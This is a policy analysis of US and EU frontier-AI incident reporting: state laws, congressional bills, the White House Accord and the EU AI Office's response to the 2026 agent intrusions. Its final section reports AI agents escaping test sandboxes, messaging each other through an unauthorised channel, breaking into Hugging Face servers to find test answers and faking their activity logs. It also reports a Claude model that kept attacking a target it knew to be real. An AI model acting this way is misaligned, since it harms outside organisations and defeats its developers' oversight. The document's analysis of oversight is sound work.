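The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland that August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He added that the agency was in extensive talks with leading developers but did not name the companies taking part in the programme. Reuters reports that CAISI also has a role in the framework, but nobody has published how the two agencies divide the testing. A company with a CAISI agreement could therefore face two reviews of one model, or a single review in which CAISI's staff follow rules that the NSA helped to write.

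### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics from different political camps argue that the United States now licenses its most capable models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the system is "voluntary" in name only, because the export controls, the delay of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together have the same effect as a licence, even though no single step created one. The Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, predicted this when Trump signed the order and, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), considered the prediction confirmed by 26 June.

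The administration's case rests on the order's wording, which lets companies choose whether to submit a model and, in section 3(c), rules out using the order as the basis for a permit. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the arrangement as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. The framework also excludes much of the industry, namely open models and probably companies with less advanced models, whereas a licensing system would normally apply to everyone who sold the product.

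The Anthropic case shows that the government can force a leading model off the market at short notice, but it is weaker evidence for licensing than its critics suppose. Cato concludes from it that companies which skip the tests are likely to face retaliation. But by Cato's own account, Anthropic had taken part in tests and been told that the model was safe, and the government still imposed the controls. The case therefore doesn't show that the government uses this power to punish companies for refusing a review, and neither think tank names a company that suffered for refusing one.

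GPT-5.6 is a better example of what critics call "licensing in practice." OpenAI wanted to launch, officials asked it to hold back, and it released the model broadly a day after the reported approval. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models off the market.

Whether it describes the later system depends on whether companies need approval to release a model after a review, and the published accounts don't make that clear. If a company can release its model after 30 days whatever the testers find, the government gets early warning and time to prepare. A company that has to wait for approval effectively needs a licence. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US review was complete, which suggests that the reviews affect companies' timing, at least for access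 by foreign governments.

The critics object to the lack of safeguards as much as to the power itself. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines under an established procedure that is tied to specific risks and overseen by Congress, whereas an AI developer has no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Cato, which opposes heavy pre-approval of AI, therefore considers the informal system in some ways worse than a formal licence. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Transformer reports that Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since a published benchmark could help both attackers and companies that want to train their models to pass it. The case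 for keeping the rules secret, including who must wait, for how long and who decides, is much weaker.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord added a third arrangement, in which the reports do not go to the government. Meta and Nvidia signed although neither had announced an agreement with CAISI. Microsoft, which has such an agreement, did not sign.

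*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to enter systems they should not. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

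CAISI is not a recipient at any of the four layers. A signatory could send CAISI the auditor's report, perhaps under their existing agreement, but the Accord does not require this. The Accord also creates no new regulatory duties, though some signatories must separately report to state governments. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

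On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting the Accord into practice, after officials met the six companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they are:

- **31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for introducing the internal controls.
- **31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for the controls in place. By the same date, it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

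The wording on the board meeting is the least strict, although directors would learn at that meeting whether the other layers work. A company could hire its auditor on the last day of December, leaving a month for any audit before the committee meets.

An advantage of reporting to a board rather than to CAISI is that directors can order management to delay a release or repair a safeguard. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay. The company hires the auditor, and the government has not explained how it will check that companies keep their promises, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the agency what role government testing still plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire someone to do it.

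Part of the answer may come from the Super Intelligence Force, the group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

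## Reporting under US state laws and bills in Congress

In the US, AI developers send their legally required safety reports mainly to state governments. California has required these reports since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. Under several bills in Congress, developers would send similar reports to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Congress has passed none of them.

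### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

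The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

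Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

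Under California's law, only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has been harmed. If hackers stole a leading model's parameters but had not used them, a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the theft to the AI Office. It would not have to report the theft to California.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend its report later. Unlike the EU's Code, the law doesn't require a final report or a root cause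 analysis.

California may learn more than the AI Office does about models that companies use only internally. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. The AI Office may never receive a Model Report on a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

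The state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. This is far below the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with revenues of $100 million has to report an incident but does not face this penalty if it fails to do so.

California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Because sharing is optional, they may not tell CAISI about an incident. They also have no power under this provision to share the three-monthly summaries. The public cannot obtain any of these documents under the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office must publish anonymised,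 aggregated information about incidents each year.

### Federal rules that California can accept

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he asked the legislature to align it with any federal standards that maintain or exceed its protections, according to Wilson Sonsini. For incident reports, the law already contains a way to do this. Section 22757.13(h) lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of California's own reporting rules. The federal document must meet two conditions:

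- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

It does not have to provide for any report to California, so the state would accept incidents being reported only to a federal agency.

Under section 22757.13(i), a developer that wants to use a designated rule must declare this to the Office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates California law, and a large developer risks the state's penalty. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

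Including guidance documents matters because Congress has not passed a reporting law. The US agencies' October 2026 practices on control incidents are voluntary, but if California designated them, state law would require a developer that chose to follow them to do so. They might not qualify, since California would have to find their reporting standards at least as strict as its own. The Office does not have to designate anything, and it is unclear whether it has done so.

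The substitution covers only incident reports, so a large developer would still have to publish its safety framework and send the quarterly summaries. Only federal rules qualify, so a report to the AI Office cannot replace one to California.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents and required annual independent audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 dropped both ideas, but other states have since taken them up.

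New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally included fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature.

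The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, shares some key definitions with California's law but keeps the 72-hour deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which is setting up an office to handle them. This office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, much as California can (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*).

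Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The bill as passed sets a 72-hour deadline for reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general (Particle News, *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*). The fines match New York's, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

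| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours; law enforcement must also hear of imminent danger |
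| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027 and must report it in all three states, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 4 March and its report to California by 16 March. The developer will probably write one account for the earliest deadline and adapt it for California.

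Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them. Law firms disagree about what the state receives. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says companies must submit a redacted report within the same 30 days, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they must provide a copy on request.

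Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have effectively set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead see an emerging patchwork. The laws require similar enough documents to support the first view. The patchwork is more visible after an incident, when a company has to deal with three sets of officials at once.

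### The bills in Congress

Two House bills would create a federal duty to report incidents. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
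| Developers covered | Those whose models the Secretary designates, by capability or other thresholds | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations |
| What they report | Attempts by a model to evade control; theft or credible attempted theft of parameters; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Unauthorised access to parameters; loss of control; deception of the developer that shows higher catastrophic risk; catastrophic harm |
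| Deadline | 7 days; sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if there is imminent danger to people |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require developers to report certain dangerous capabilities even if no incident has occurred. A developer that finds its model can materially help someone make a biological weapon would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department, even if it has never released the model. The same rule would apply to a model that can, unprompted, automate much of the work of building better AI, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

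The bill defines a near miss narrowly, as serious harm that was reasonably likely and was avoided only because of luck or other circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, a model might give a user a workable plan for disabling a power grid that the user lacks the skill to carry out. If the developer's filter had blocked the plan, the event would not be a near miss, although the model's capability might still be reportable.

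In return, courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local authority could use it to regulate the company or take enforcement action. Officials could still act on it to prevent a danger, or punish the company for breaking the reporting rules. This protection, which EU providers do not get, would remove much of the fear that might keep a company from reporting. However, investigators would need to establish any underlying violation from other evidence.

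The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, borrows much of its language from SB 53 but removes the requirement of death or injury from the triggers for stolen parameters and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Developers would therefore have to report a theft of parameters to the Commerce Department within 72 hours even if it caused no death or injury, in which case California would not require a report. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers that break the rules.

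The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, a company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which bears on the complaint that the government already licenses models informally. The government might still restrict models on other grounds, though.

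A third proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). That is ten times its present budget. CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and evaluate AI systems. It would also have overseen the draft's binding rules for large developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act gives that work to the new Under Secretary. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, is backing separate legislation to authorise a federal center for AI security and innovation, according to GovTech's *Texas Republicans Push Federal AI Oversight Bills*.

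### The bills after the November elections

Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. By mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

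Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control that Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

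Moran's bill no longer has the advantage of a Republican majority, and he was its only sponsor when he introduced it. But according to a Reuters report that PYMNTS cites, he kept incident reporting separate from the larger disputes because he thought this would help it win votes from both parties. He now co-chairs a bipartisan caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

President Trump could veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The White House, which called in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", may oppose a bill that leaves strict state laws in place.

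### One national rule or stricter state duties

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, has caused more disagreement than the reporting duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

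Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have stopped states, for three years, from regulating how companies build AI models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of frontier models, but judged it harmful on balance because of its pre-emption clause.

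The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one standard for companies in all 50 states. At a debate on 1 December, he warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes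 that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

These arguments are stronger for state AI laws in general than for the three frontier laws, because few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations. For a large developer, the better argument is that filing one report with one competent agency would leave its staff more time to contain the damage in the first three days after an incident.

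Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a long freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the same debate. Alan Butler of EPIC argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

The July text already largely does that for incident reporting. Its deadline is as short as New York's and its triggers are broader than California's, so the states would lose few duties that are stricter today. But they could not tighten the rules later, and they would depend on an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. That official could enforce the rules weakly, though attorneys general who opted in could still sue.

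On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She has not released the full text. Fiefia's Utah bill, which died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", would have given developers 15 days to report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under floor preemption, a stricter federal deadline of 72 hours, for example, would override that provision.

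A state law would be harder to judge if it required reports within 48 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, because it would be stricter than the federal bill on timing but cover fewer incidents. Someone would have to decide whether such a law is "more protective" overall, and until then a careful company would report under both the state and federal rules.

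## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: who was told, and under what duty

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public. It is unclear whether they also told AISI or CAISI. Californian officials concluded that OpenAI's case did not meet the state law's threshold for reporting.

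### The intrusions

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of their safeguards and kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access. The models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck broke out of the sandbox, exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

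Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Mission Local reports that 700 agents joined the attack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards that it had removed for the test.

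OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had supplied the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was not. Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. But in the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

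Anthropic considers its case closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view because it sells the model, but the view fits most of the facts, since Claude used a connection that people had left open, while OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier.

### Who knew, and when

The dates of discovery, notice to the affected organisations and publication come from the two companies' own accounts.

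| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First known activity | May: agents reach the internet without permission | April: earliest intrusion |
| Discovery | 19 July: security alert; 20 July: OpenAI links it to Hugging Face | 23 July: review begins; 24 July: all three cases identified |
| Notice to affected organisations | 20 July: Hugging Face; others later | 27 July: two organisations reached, one still not reached by 30 July |
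| Notice to the European Commission | Before publication; exact date unknown | Before publication; exact date unknown |
| Notice to AISI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to US federal bodies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice to California | No formal report known | No formal report known |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| AI Office's first request | Probably 24 August | Probably 24 August |
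| AI Office's further questions | 6 November | 6 November |

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and published the next day, so it must have briefed the Commission within about a day. Anthropic had up to six days to brief the Commission between identifying its cases and publishing them.

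OpenAI's description of its response names its lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the affected companies, but no public authority. Anthropic's account doesn't mention notifying one either. Both companies had informed the European Commission, but their accounts leave that out too, so the omission of AISI and CAISI is weak evidence that those bodies weren't told.

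Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. By contrast, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing and might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

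The known scale of the intrusions grew after the first disclosure. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found that agents used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 1 October the company had warned over 100 organisations of possible intrusions by its agents. According to Mission Local, Reuters also linked OpenAI to a separate incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. It is unknown whether OpenAI had told the Commission about that incident before the press reported it.

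### The Commission's two rounds of questions

The AI Office sent formal requests to both companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It sent them before 14 October, the date Faisal gives, because Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies. Commissioner Virkkunen discussed the requests in a speech in Dublin on 14 October.

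The Commission probably sent the companies its first round of requests in August, and the public learned in October who had received them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also places the approach to the companies in October. But the Commission was already reviewing replies by 11 October, and the subjects Virkkunen described match those of the requests it sent to leading developers on 24 August.

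In this first round, the Office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026).

The second round, on Friday 6 November, was about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

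Uuk notes that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the Commission received the replies on 24 November. It reports two requests to each company, which fits a first round in August and a second in November.

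On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### One intrusion under each set of rules

Suppose that OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, the day it established that its agents were involved. Only the EU and Californian rules in the following table were in force at the time. The other rows show how later rules and unpassed bills would apply to the same facts.

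| Rules | Does the intrusion meet the definition? | Who must be told | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice's deadlines | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach; disputed because the models were under test | AI Office | 25 July, or 4 August if it counts only as serious harm to property |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
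| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California's, so the same doubt | Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same definition, same doubt | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Probably, as loss of control | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 23 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Probably, as an attempt to evade control | Secretary of Commerce | 27 July |
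| US agencies' practices of October 2026 | Yes, as a control incident | US government, voluntarily | No binding date |
| United Kingdom | No mandatory scheme for AI incidents | Nobody | None |

OpenAI briefed the Commission well within the Code's five-day limit, but the briefing may not have contained everything the Code requires in a first report. Virkkunen confirmed in November that the company had filed reports but did not give their dates. Anthropic identified its cases on 24 July, so its five-day period would have ended on 29 July, the day before it went public.

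The result in California depends on one of the law's four triggers. The other three require injury, death or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any from this intrusion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, broke the remaining trigger into its parts:

- **Deception of the developer.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
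- **Behaviour outside a test designed to provoke it.** This was arguably met, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **A materially higher catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest part to satisfy, because the intrusion caused limited financial harm and was a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

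The evidence of deception became stronger on 26 August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the agents' behaviour. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". The office later added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened a separate investigation into the OpenAI case.

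The Claude cases fit the Californian definition even less well. Anthropic reports that none of its models deliberately tried to escape the test environment, and they mostly acted on a false belief that came from Anthropic's instructions.

The choice of discovery date matters as much as the definition. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. If that already counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 10 July, a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An official reading the report might have asked why testing had resumed. OpenAI could answer that the takeover was internal, that it had repaired the service and that its incident leaders did not yet understand how the agents were cooperating. The Commission interprets the definition as covering breaches of a model's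 physical infrastructure, but whether that includes a service for delivering software to test environments is debatable.

### Whether the AI Act reaches internal tests

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) said that legal experts doubted in October that the Act applied, because both companies' incidents happened during tests.

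The wording favours the companies, at least for OpenAI's research model. OpenAI never intended to sell it, so all of its use was arguably research. The exemption also has a practical reason, since developers test dangerous capabilities so that they can build safeguards before release, and they might test less if each experiment triggered the full set of legal duties.

According to Faisal, Commission officials argue that the exemption stops covering a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Ordinary experiments would remain exempt under this reading. Its weakness is that Article 2(8) describes an activity and when it takes place, without mentioning effects. The article does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it is an awkward fit for a test that reached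 the real world by accident.

Another argument starts from Article 55, which, as KultureGeek points out, requires companies with systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On this view the Commission has to show that a company already subject to the Act ignored a foreseeable risk, not that the Act regulates the experiment. The duty to notify the Commission of a large model can arise before training starts, which also suggests that the Act covers more than finished products.

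The companies could reply that Article 55 covers development only for models that reach the market, and that a specific exemption should override a general duty. The answer may therefore depend on which model the Commission bases its case on.

GPT-5.6 Sol would be the safest choice. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, two days before the break-in, so if the launch included the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to invoke the exemption for activity before a model reaches the market. However, the research model carried out the main intrusion, while GPT-5.6's agents repeated a method of attack and copied some private data. The Commission might try to connect the two models, since it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, but it is unclear whether they share such a run.

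A company could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that ended before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine model providers began. The intrusions took place in July or earlier, though the providers' duties had applied for a year by 2 August. This argument would not cover incomplete follow-up reports or misleading replies after that date.

If a ruling favoured the companies, the AI Office would have to rely on them to volunteer information about many of the most capable models. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to be usually more capable than the public versions, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. Even if a ruling adopted the officials' argument, the exemption would still cover an agent that escaped its sandbox but affected nobody outside.

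### What voluntary notice achieved

Voluntary disclosure worked better in these cases than one would expect from the legal duties alone. Both companies notified the Commission early. OpenAI's publication led Anthropic to search its records, and it found three intrusions that the victims it reached had missed. OpenAI's technical report is far more detailed than the short statement of facts that California would have required.

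It even answers several of the questions Arnold and Llerena said were still open in July. They had asked how OpenAI detected the breach, how long it took and whether similar incidents had happened before. Five weeks later, OpenAI published the dates, including those of the warnings it missed.

But OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded, according to Mission Local. A company has the most to lose from findings on those subjects, and an authority that enforces safety rules would probably want to start with them.

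The Commission also could not tell from individual companies' reports how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe. Compulsory reporting would only partly solve this problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went undetected for about three months, and no deadline in the table above would have started during that time.

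Several lawyers and politicians concluded from the summer's events that reporting should be compulsory and that governments need the power to investigate. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said in August that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). In their July article, Arnold and Llerena proposed that companies report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. They argued that California's approach is backwards because a company has to establish that an event shows deception or a higher catastrophic risk before it owes a report, but officials need the report to find that out.

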